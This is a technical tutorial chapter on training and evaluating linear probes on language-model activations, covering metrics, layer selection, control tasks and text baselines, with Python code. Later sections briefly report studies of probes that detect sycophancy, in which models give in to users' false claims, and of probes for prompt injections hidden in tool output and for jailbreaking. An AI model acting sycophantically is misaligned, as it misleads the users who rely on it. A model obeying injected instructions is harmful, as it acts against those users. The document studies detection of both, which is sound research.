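*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings. In its simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both get weights of equal size. In another example, the sensor with no class information gets twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where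 to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Probe weights are a filter, and multiplying them by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. In the two-dimensional example, Σ · (1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along the first coordinate only. Using the covariance of all the data instead of the within-class covariance changes the 0.36 but not the zero.

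According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), this conversion completely removes the influence of coordinates like x₂ for linear discriminant analysis without regularisation. Regularisation can leave some of that influence in place. With γ = 1, for example, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.4), and multiplying by Σ gives (0.68, 0.4), which still wrongly includes the second coordinate. For a two-class concept, it is simpler to look at Δμ itself, though it shows only where the classes differ in this dataset, whatever the cause.

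Using another explanation method instead of the weights may not help. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a range of popular methods on a similar two-dimensional problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Most of the methods assigned importance to the uninformative coordinate when the noise was correlated.

Logistic regression also tilts its weights to cancel noise. This helps when reading a concept, as the 80% result shows. Marks and Tegmark regard it as a deficiency when the aim is to find the direction that represents truth, and they prefer the difference in means for finding it. A researcher who wants to change activations along a direction has reason to save both the logistic regression weights and the difference in means.

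### Standardisation, penalty and threshold

**Standardisation** subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. This matters because the effect of the L2 penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations were ten times as large, weights a tenth of the size would produce the same scores, and the penalty would be a hundred times smaller. Without standardisation, a penalty strength that works for one model or layer could be far too weak or too strong for another.

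The researcher should compute the means and standard deviations from the training examples only, and has to save them with the probe. To use the probe on raw activations, the researcher divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjusts the constant to match. Standardising also changes the difference-in-means direction. In the original units, each coordinate of Δμ is divided by its variance, which corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations. Two researchers who report a "difference in means" may therefore have used different directions.

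The **penalty** is needed because a probe has so many weights. With 2,048 coordinates and 400 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so 100% training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the label. Without a penalty, the weights would also keep growing during training, because larger weights make the probe's correct answers more confident. The penalty stops this growth and favours directions that many examples support.

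scikit-learn, the standard Python library for simple classifiers, sets the strength through a number C, which equals 1/(2λ) in the notation above. A small C means a strong penalty. Mendi and Bent used C = 0.1. It is better to try several values, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and compare them on part of the training data.

The **decision threshold** separates yes from no. Logistic regression sets it by learning a constant b along with the weights w, but the difference in means gives only the weights. Setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts the threshold halfway between the class means μ₁ and μ₀, which is reasonable if the classes are equally common and similarly spread out.

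If one class is rare, the threshold should usually change. For the corrected direction Σ⁻¹Δμ, this means adding log(π/(1 − π)) to the score, where π is the proportion of positive examples. In Mendi and Bent's dataset, π is 13%, so the adjustment is −1.9 and an example needs stronger evidence to count as positive. The class weights β have the opposite effect, because they train the probe as if both classes were equally common. If such a probe is otherwise well calibrated, an example it scores at 50% has only a 13% chance of being positive in data where 13% of examples are positive. The researcher should set the threshold before looking at the test labels, because it is part of the probe.

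### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, is easy to understand and works well when the classes are about equally common. But in Mendi and Bent's data, a classifier that always answered "stay silent" would reach 87% without using the activations.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the probe's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. The classifier that always predicts "stay silent" scores 0% on one class and 100% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. This is the right measure when the classes differ in size and the probe has to give a yes or no. Yu and colleagues used it because the labels 0 and 1 were not equally common in their data.

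**AUROC** is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the two-dimensional example, it is 0.76 for the difference in means and 0.88 for the corrected direction. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing layers or kinds of probe, where a badly placed threshold could make a good direction look bad.

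When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the language model itself, macro-F1, which depends on the threshold, fell from 0.455 to 0.357 as the share of "speak" examples in the training data rose from 13% to 50%. AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, was 0.66 at 50%, close to the 0.637 of the model before fine-tuning, so the model ranked the situations about as well as before but spoke up too often.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when positives are rare. Suppose a probe classifies 80% of each class correctly. If 13% of the examples are positive, about 37% of the examples it flags are positive. If 1% are positive, that falls to about 4%. Anyone who plans to use a probe as an alarm should report what fraction of its alarms would be false at the expected frequency of positives.

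With a grouped split, it is best to compute AUROC separately in each round and average the results, because each round trains a new probe and scores from different probes are not on the same scale. AUROC and balanced accuracy are both undefined for a held-out group whose examples all have the same label.

The average also depends on how it weights the groups. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the family type has 16 stories and the company type has 120. Averaging over rounds counts both types equally, while pooling the predictions gives the company stories far more influence.

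### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy p on n independent examples, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 85% on 200 test examples has a standard error of √(0.85 · 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 80% to 90%. A probe that gets 85% is therefore hard to distinguish from one that gets 82%, even if both are tested on the same 200 examples. Halving the interval's width takes 800 examples.

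The formula underestimates the standard error when test examples come in groups. Suppose the 200 examples are ten variants each of 20 stories, and the probe's successes on variants of the same story have a correlation of 0.3. The examples carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 9 · 0.3) ≈ 54 independent ones, and the standard error almost doubles to 4.9 points. A simple remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole stories at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error. The method also works for AUROC.

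Fitting a logistic regression is a convex problem, so training with different random seeds should produce nearly the same probe each time. The spread over repeated random splits is more informative, but the splits reuse the same examples. Mendi and Bent report an AUROC of 0.976 ± 0.045 after the model has finished reasoning, where 0.045 is the standard deviation over ten splits of 196 examples. This standard deviation describes how much the score depends on the split and is not a standard error for new data.

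### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Most researchers train a probe on every layer and want to report the best one. Choosing it by test accuracy inflates the result. For example, suppose a model has 16 layers, none of which contains the concept, and the test set has 200 examples. Each probe has a true accuracy of 50%, measured with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 16 would score about 56% on average. Trying four readout positions at each layer makes 64 candidates and raises this to about 58%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always upward.

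This mistake is easy to copy from the layer-sweep example on lmprobe's page, which scores every layer on `test_prompts`, picks the best layer from those scores and then uses that layer to make predictions for the same prompts. The example is fine as a demonstration of the commands, but a score from those predictions would be biased upwards.

Heidari and colleagues report that the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of their six models. Picking the best layer by its test score biases this figure upward, although averaging over ten resampled test sets keeps the bias small. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank the prompts in the wrong order. Reversing its sign after seeing this would be another choice made on the test set.

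Nested selection avoids the bias by choosing the layer using only the training data. The outer loop holds out one scenario type, and the inner loop splits the remaining types to compare layers and penalties. A probe with the best layer and penalty is then trained on all the remaining types and tested once on the held-out type. In the code below, `X` contains the activations, with shape (examples, layers, coordinates), and `scenario` gives the type of each example.

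```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score
from sklearn.model_selection import (
    GridSearchCV, GroupKFold, LeaveOneGroupOut)
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

pipe = make_pipeline(
    StandardScaler(),
    LogisticRegression(class_weight="balanced", max_iter=2000))
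grid = {"logisticregression__C": [0.001, 0.01, 0.1]}

for train, test in LeaveOneGroupOut().split(X, y, scenario):
    searches = []
    for layer in range(X.shape[1]):
        s = GridSearchCV(pipe, grid, scoring="roc_auc",
                         cv=GroupKFold(n_splits=4))
        s.fit(X[train, layer], y[train], groups=scenario[train])
        searches.append(s)
    best = int(np.argmax([s.best_score_ for s in searches]))
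    scores = searches[best].decision_function(X[test, best])
    print(best, roc_auc_score(y[test], scores))
```

Because the scaler is part of the pipeline, it is never fitted on test examples. With eight scenario types and 16 layers, the inner loops fit 8 · 16 · 3 · 4 = 1,536 small classifiers, but the language model doesn't have to run again. The best layer may differ from round to round, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Running the inner selection once more on all the data gives one final probe.

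A researcher can also fix the layer in advance. Before their experiments, Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 0.44 of the way through each model, which meant layer 14 of 32 in the Llama and Qwen models and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. In a later sweep over ten depths, the AUROC at this depth, averaged over their three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. In a 16-layer model, the same fraction gives layer 7. Probes for other concepts may score highest at other layers, so a plot of the scores at every layer is still worth publishing beside the result for the chosen one.

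## Comparing the probe with baselines and control tasks

Suppose a probe for dangerous requests reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on scenario types it wasn't trained on. A classifier that only counts words might reach 0.89 without running the language model. To interpret the probe's score, a researcher has to compare it with the scores of simpler classifiers trained on the same labels, or of the same probe trained on altered labels or activations, all tested on the same folds. The table lists the usual comparisons.

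| Comparison | What a clear win for the real probe rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The score only reflects how common each class is | Every other explanation |
| Shuffled labels | Luck, and some errors in the evaluation | Any real pattern in the data, wanted or not |
| Control task | The probe could do as well with arbitrary labels per word | Whether the pattern it found is the concept |
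| Text-only classifier | Word counts explain the score | Clues that a better text classifier would find |
| Token embeddings | The meanings of single words explain the score | Word order and simple context |
| Random weights | The input and the architecture explain the score | Which learned features the probe relies on |

The majority class matters only for plain accuracy, because a constant answer always gets a balanced accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5.

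### Shuffled labels

Here the researcher permutes the labels across the examples, then trains and tests the probe exactly as before. Training accuracy will usually stay at 100%. With 200 activations from Llama 3.2 1B, for example, a perfect fit only requires weights that satisfy 200 equations:

w·hᵢ + b = tᵢ

Here tᵢ is +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. The probe's 2,048 weights and constant give 2,049 unknowns. If none of the activations is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to 1, the equations have infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are. The same probe scores about 50% on new examples because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the activations.

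A score well above chance on shuffled labels points to a fault in the evaluation. For instance, a script that picks the best of 16 layers by test accuracy can report up to about 56% on shuffled labels.

Repeating the shuffle gives a p-value. If k of m shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then p = (k + 1)/(m + 1), so 99 runs that all score lower give p = 0.01. Each run has to repeat every choice that went into the real score. With the nested search from the previous section, which fits 1,536 classifiers, 99 runs require about 152,000 fits. Fixing the layer and penalty in advance reduces this to 8 fits per run. If all the variants of a story share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between stories, not between single examples. Otherwise the shuffled scores will vary too little and the p-value will be too small.

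The shuffled-label test is easy to pass. Even a probe that detects question marks instead of danger will pass it, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to punctuation as well as to danger. Shuffling labels one example at a time also fails to reveal near-copies on both sides of a split, because the copies no longer share a label.

### Control tasks

A control task also uses random labels, but it assigns one to each distinct word (word type) rather than to each occurrence. If "river" is randomly labelled an adjective, it keeps that label in every sentence of the training and test sets. A probe that memorises each word's label during training can therefore use it on the test set, which it can't do with shuffled labels.

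People easily confuse control tasks with label shuffling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, which fits either method. A reader who shuffled labels because of this would get a control score near chance for almost any probe, and so would judge it selective.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers, to identify the part of speech of each word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English sentences. The training set had 39,832 sentences, and there were 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, in proportion to how often the tags occur, and gave that tag to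 every occurrence of the word. A probe can solve this task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Its best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

**Selectivity** is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on ELMo's first layer, it was

97.2% − 71.2% = 26.0 percentage points.

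A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is close to the linear probe's, but its selectivity is only 4.5 points, so that accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

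For a probe on single words, the control labels take four lines. In this code, `word` contains the word at each readout position:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
types = np.unique(word)
draw = dict(zip(types, rng.choice(y, size=len(types))))
y_control = np.array([draw[w] for w in word])
```

Drawing the random labels from `y` keeps each label about as common as it is in the real task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) followed the same two steps for part-of-speech data in African languages, assigning a random tag to each distinct word and then relabelling the corpus.

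Giving every English word its most common tag is usually right about nine times in ten, so a probe that ignored context would do far better on the real tags than on the random ones. The 71.2% on random tags is therefore not the part of the 97.2% that comes from memory. Selectivity shows how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, but it doesn't measure how much the activations add to a list of words and their usual tags.

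*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language. A control task gives "love" the same tag every time, although in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution to a control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but it was more selective (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make a word's identity easier to read, which would help with both tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem with a method that uses prompting instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This made it the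 least selective method in the study, although another test there had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Activations carry the word's identity, which determines its random tag in the control task.

For a probe on whole prompts, a control task can assign random labels to templates or topics, if the prompts have them, instead of word types. In the 64 driving-test stories from the previous section, a researcher could give each template one random label. If examples from the same template are in both the training set and the test set, the control score measures how well the probe can recognise templates. If the split holds out whole templates, the control score falls to chance, because the training set has no information about a new template's label. A grouped split therefore prevents the memorising that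 this control task would measure.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to positions. It takes hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and trains probes to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between individual states and their labels. Selectivity against this second control, measured in AUROC, was positive for all 50 probes, with means of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen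 2.5 7B, so the probes must use something besides position.

A selective probe can still detect something other than the target property. The question-mark detector would be highly selective, because it scores 99% on its real labels and could not learn a random label for each topic nearly as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

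### Text-only classifiers

A text-only baseline would catch the question-mark detector, provided it counts punctuation. The most common version uses **TF-IDF** (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. In its basic form, the number is

(occurrences in this text) × log(number of texts / number of texts with the word).

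In a collection of 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in 10 of them gets a factor of log(100) ≈ 4.6, and a word that occurs in 900 gets log(1.11) ≈ 0.1. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, so the classifier has the same form as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a recipe worth copying. To predict which prompts are unsafe, it tried four inputs on the same eight folds as its probes: single words, single words plus pairs of neighbours, sequences of three to five characters inside words, and simply the length of the prompt in characters. It then used the strongest, the character sequences, as the baseline. The following code trains such a classifier on the grouped folds from the previous section, with `texts` as a NumPy array of strings:

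```python
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import TfidfVectorizer

text_clf = make_pipeline(
    TfidfVectorizer(analyzer="char_wb", ngram_range=(3, 5)),
    LogisticRegression(class_weight="balanced", max_iter=2000))

for train, test in LeaveOneGroupOut().split(texts, y, scenario):
    text_clf.fit(texts[train], y[train])
    scores = text_clf.decision_function(texts[test])
    print(roc_auc_score(y[test], scores))
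```

The text classifier used as a baseline should receive exactly the text that precedes the readout position. If the researcher records activations at the end of the model's answer, that text should include the answer. The researcher should also tune the baseline as carefully as the probe, including a search over regularization penalties, because a poorly tuned baseline can make the probe look better than it is.

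The number to report is the gap between the two scores, with its own error estimate. The cluster bootstrap from the previous section can estimate this error if it scores both classifiers on the same stories in each resample and takes the difference. Both classifiers tend to fail on the same hard examples, so the gap's error is often smaller than two separate intervals would suggest.

The test cases matter as much as the folds. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect attacks hidden in tool output, such as a web page the model has opened. It scores the probes and a word-count classifier by how well they rank an attack above its "clean twin", a matching case without the attack. It also measures how often they flag clean twins, look-alikes and harmless instructions. These cases are hard for a classifier that has learned only which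 topics or formats accompany attacks.

### Token embeddings and random weights

TF-IDF starts with no knowledge of language. If "explosive" is in the training set and "detonator" is not, it can't tell that the two are related. Token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer, do contain such knowledge, because words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Averaging them gives an input as wide as an activation:

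```python
from mlx_lm import load

model, tokenizer = load("mlx-community/Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-4bit")
ids = tokenizer.encode(prompt)
e = model.model.embed_tokens(mx.array(ids))[1:]   # skip begin-of-text
x = np.array(e.astype(mx.float32).mean(axis=0))
```

A linear probe on this average gives the score

w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n + b

A probe on the average token embedding gives each token a fixed score, w·eᵢ, regardless of its neighbours, and averages the scores. It can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". If a probe on layer 8 beats it, the layers have added information from context, though that could be as simple as whether "not" comes before an adjective. The baseline has to use the average even when the layer 8 probe reads only the last token, because the chat template ends every prompt with the same token, which always has the same embedding.

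For a random-weights baseline, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers and records activations as before. In Alain and Bengio's digit network, even untrained layers improved the probe's score, so a probe can score well on a network that hasn't been trained. An untrained transformer also preserves a lot of its input. The residual stream carries each token's vector through the layers, and even random attention mixes in vectors from earlier tokens, so a probe on the last token may have access to the word count in scrambled form.

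A simple way to randomise a model is to redraw each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. This requires the 16-bit version, because a 4-bit model packs its weights into whole numbers that can't be redrawn one by one. Redrawing all the weights shows how much the architecture and the input contribute alone. Redrawing only the layers and keeping the trained token vectors shows what the trained layers add to those vectors. The baseline needs several draws because the random weights differ each time.

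The random-model control works only if the researcher trains a new probe on the random model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) instead trained probes on one model and transferred them to others, including a randomly initialised one, by aligning the activations. On the random model, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for four of five concepts, and 0.63 for harmful content. This is good evidence that the transfer depends on what the target model has learned, but it does not show how well a probe trained on the random model's own activations would do. That score would probably be higher.

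### Refusals and wrong answers in ConfabQA

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied text baselines systematically on an M1 Pro Mac with 16 GB of memory, a setup many readers could match. He ran the models through PyTorch, not MLX, but his comparisons would work on any recorded activations. His main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and activation vectors of 2,048 numbers. When it can't answer a factual question correctly, it either refuses or confabulates, giving a fluent and confident wrong answer. Kazei tested whether the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output, predicts whether it will refuse or confabulate.

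Kazei built a set of 784 questions, ConfabQA, to avoid a confound in earlier work. If a dataset contains only easy questions about the past and questions about events after the model's training data ends, the questions the model gets wrong are nearly the same as the recent ones, and a probe can succeed by detecting the year 2025. He therefore added 153 obscure questions about older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the recent ones. In total, it gave 235 correct answers, 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. The same model graded the answers, using a separate prompt.

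At every layer, Kazei standardised the activations, reduced them to their 16 main directions of variation and fitted a logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation. He then compared the probe's accuracy at the best layer with that of the strongest of four baselines: TF-IDF on the question; simple features such as length and year; those features plus the subject area; and those features plus both the subject area and the question's category (well-known, obscure or recent). The table gives accuracies in percent.

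| The probe predicts | Questions | Majority class | Strongest baseline | Probe | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| The same, recent questions only | 393 | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |
| Correct or not | 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| The same, older questions only | 296 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| The same, obscure questions only | 153 | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
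| Recent or older question | 784 | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | +3.0 |

On older questions, the correctness probe beats the majority class by 32.1 points, but it beats a text baseline that never saw the model's activations by only 3.0 points. For all questions, the gain over the text baseline is 2.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation between folds, 3.1 points. For refusals, the gain is 7.4 points, about four times the standard deviation of 1.9 points. All 147 refusals concern recent questions, but this gain can't come from recognising recent questions, because it is larger when the wrong answers also concern them.

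Kazei compared the probe's best score over 29 sets of activations with the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe. He notes this, and a test with shuffled labels led him to dismiss gains of around one point. He also didn't group the folds, although the questions come from 21 template files and include near-copies. He thinks this helps the baselines at least as much as the probe. The strongest baseline for correctness uses the category the question writer assigned, which the text alone does not contain. This favours the baseline. Compared with simple text features, the probe gains 5.1 points.

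The grading matters more. Kazei had a second system with web access grade all 784 answers, and it agreed with the first on 87% of them. With the new labels, the refusal probe's gain over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. This reversal makes the contrast between refusals and correctness less certain than it looks in the table. The rerun used only TF-IDF as the baseline, so it doesn't show whether the correctness probe would also beat the version with categories.

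The refusal probe did best on the last entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states, which has already gone through the final normalisation and is one matrix away from the logits. Most refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei passed the probe's direction through the output head, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The probe seems to detect the word the model is about to write. A simpler baseline, which the study doesn't include, would be to generate one token and check whether it is a typical refusal word. In samples of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers to recent questions, all the refusals and three of the wrong answers began with such a word. At those rates, the first token alone would classify about 94% of the 393 cases correctly, compared with 87% for the probe. The estimate is rough because the samples are small, but someone who only wants to predict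 refusals may not need a probe.

Other models gave different results. On ConfabQA, the refusal probe gained 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the variation between folds. For correctness, Kazei also used PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Llama's probe beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, and Qwen's by 4.4 and 9.6. Llama refuses far more often, and the correctness label counts refusals as incorrect, so its probe might have been detecting refusals. But its gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the refusals. He could have concluded from Qwen's ConfabQA results alone that small models' activations reveal almost nothing about whether their answers are correct.

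### How far words go for other concepts

The gap varies a lot between concepts. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied whether a model gives in when a user insists on a false claim (factual sycophancy) or an opinion. They read the activation at the end of the model's reply and trained a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the replies.

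| Model | Kind of sycophancy | Text-only AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

This is not surprising, since the wording of a reply usually shows when the model has given in. One of Gemma's replies begins "You're right to push back." Baez and colleagues had also cut each reply down to the part that states the model's position. Each test set had about 100 examples, so an AUROC of 0.9 from a single split has a standard error of about 0.03. The scores are averages over five splits, but gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 are still hard to distinguish from zero. Only Llama's gap of 0.08 for opinions is fairly large. Probing the last token before the reply would better test whether the model is already set to give in, because neither classifier would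 see the reply.

Lee and Kondor compared a TF-IDF text classifier with probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred to Qwen2.5-3B without new labels. Their test sets came in three versions: the standard one, one that excludes texts containing any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF, and one in which positive and negative texts have similar vocabularies. Each cell gives the AUROC of the TF-IDF classifier, then the probe's.

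| Concept | Standard | Top words removed | Vocabulary matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 / 0.951 | 0.751 / 0.969 | 0.706 / 0.852 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 / 0.966 | 0.702 / 0.944 | 0.831 / 0.969 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 / 0.934 | undefined | 0.828 / 0.778 |
| Moderation | 0.867 / 0.836 | 0.784 / 0.907 | 0.725 / 0.767 |

On the standard test, word counts alone are enough to detect most toxicity and nearly all jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Transfer puts the probes at a disadvantage, but even the original probe on the 7B model scored only 0.974 for jailbreaking. Every jailbreaking example in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing those words left no positive examples to score. On this benchmark, a score of 0.97 is little evidence that a jailbreaking probe detects more than suspicious words. The gap between probes and word counts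 is wider for sentiment, at 0.12, because word counts have trouble with phrases like "not bad".

The column with the top words removed is biased against the text classifier, because the classifier's best features determined which texts to drop. On the matched test, which is fairer, the toxicity gap grows from about 0.05 to 0.15. Words explain most of the toxicity score on the standard test, but much less when the two classes use similar vocabulary.

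*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that the best word-count classifier did significantly worse than the probe when both were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets. The probe was an attention probe, which also learns how much weight to give each token, so part of its advantage may come from this extra flexibility.

Accuracy at the first few layers can also hint at how much the wording contributes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) sorted 1,128 exam and student questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a teachers' scale that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. Probes did much better than the 16.7% expected from guessing even at the earliest layers, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute to surface cues in the wording.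 Accuracy passed 90% between layer 2 and layer 11, depending on the model. They report that the models' representations go beyond what standard text baselines capture, but the errors suggest that wording still matters. Most confusions were between neighbouring levels, but the probes also mixed up "apply" and "create", which are three levels apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect this is because both kinds of question are often phrased as instructions.

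### When the text baseline does just as well

A model may represent a concept even when the probe only ties with the text baseline. It can represent toxicity, for example, even if obvious words also let a text classifier detect it. If the text classifier already scores 0.98, a probe has hardly any room to do better, so the comparison is uninformative. In the toxicity results, the gap between the probe and the baseline was modest on the standard test but large when the vocabulary no longer indicated which texts were toxic.

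The prompt and the model's fixed weights determine the activations, so the activations can't contain any information about the label that isn't already in those two. A text classifier with enough capacity and training data could therefore match any probe on a prompt, and the best candidate would be another language model. A probe that beats TF-IDF has beaten only one way of using the text. Kazei calls his baselines a likely lower bound on what a generic text classifier could extract.

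A small training set can by itself produce a gap between the probe and a text baseline. Lee and Kondor's text classifier for toxicity scored 0.67 with 25 labels, 0.84 with 500 and 0.90 with all of the roughly 5,000 available. A language model has already learned from its training data which words are insulting, while a TF-IDF classifier must learn each one from the labels. With a few hundred examples, a probe may score higher only because the model has learned more vocabulary. Averaged token embeddings contain some of the same information, so a probe on them is the better baseline for a small dataset. You can also train the probe and the baseline on increasing numbers of examples. If the gap closes as the training set grows, the probe's advantage was mostly that it needed fewer labels, which may still be useful.

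If a probe only ties with the text baseline, a researcher can collect new test cases in which the words don't reveal the label. For a probe trained to detect dangerous requests, these might be harmless questions about killing a computer process and dangerous requests phrased politely in everyday language. If the probe still separates harmless from dangerous requests and the text classifier no longer does, the activations carry information beyond word counts. If both fail, the original score came from vocabulary, and this probe offers no evidence that the model represents danger. The model might still represent it at another layer or in a form this probe can't detect.

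## Linear or flexible probes, and what a low score means

A linear probe misses any concept that a weighted sum of coordinates can't express. A small neural network can learn more complicated patterns, so it sometimes succeeds where a linear probe fails. Researchers disagree about which probe's score is more informative about the language model, and therefore about what a low score means.

### The case for the strongest probe

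Alain and Bengio, and later Hewitt and Liang, favoured simple probes, which are less able to compute the answer themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, instead recommends using whichever probe predicts the labels best, however complex it is. The argument has four premises.

1. Probing should measure how much information an activation R carries about a label T. This is the mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known.
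2. A probe can overestimate the remaining uncertainty but can't underestimate it, apart from sampling error.
3. Different texts always produce different activations.
4. Processing a text can't add information about its label.

The first two premises are reasons to use bigger probes. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, its loss on that label is −log₂ p bits. Its average loss is at least H(T | R), the uncertainty about the label T that remains when the vector R is known. For English part-of-speech tags, the uncertainty is 3.61 bits without the vectors, and the best probe on BERT's vectors reduces it to 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe would leave more uncertainty and make them look less informative than they are.

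If no two texts share an activation, the activation determines the text, so no information is lost. No layer can add information either, so every layer has exactly as much information about the label as the text itself. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on every layer, and its score would measure a property of the language rather than of the model.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different activations, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved this for transformer language models and found no two inputs with the same activation in billions of tests on six models. The proof treats activations as real numbers, but actual models round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also points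 out. In models like Llama, the argument covers only the prompt up to the readout position.

### Why ease of extraction matters

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers networks with random weights, so by this measure an untrained model has as much information about the sentiment of a review as a trained one. That is rarely what a researcher wants to know. The two models, and the layers within them, differ in how easily a classifier can extract the information. Similarly, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the activations uniquely determine the input text, but computing it efficiently is difficult.

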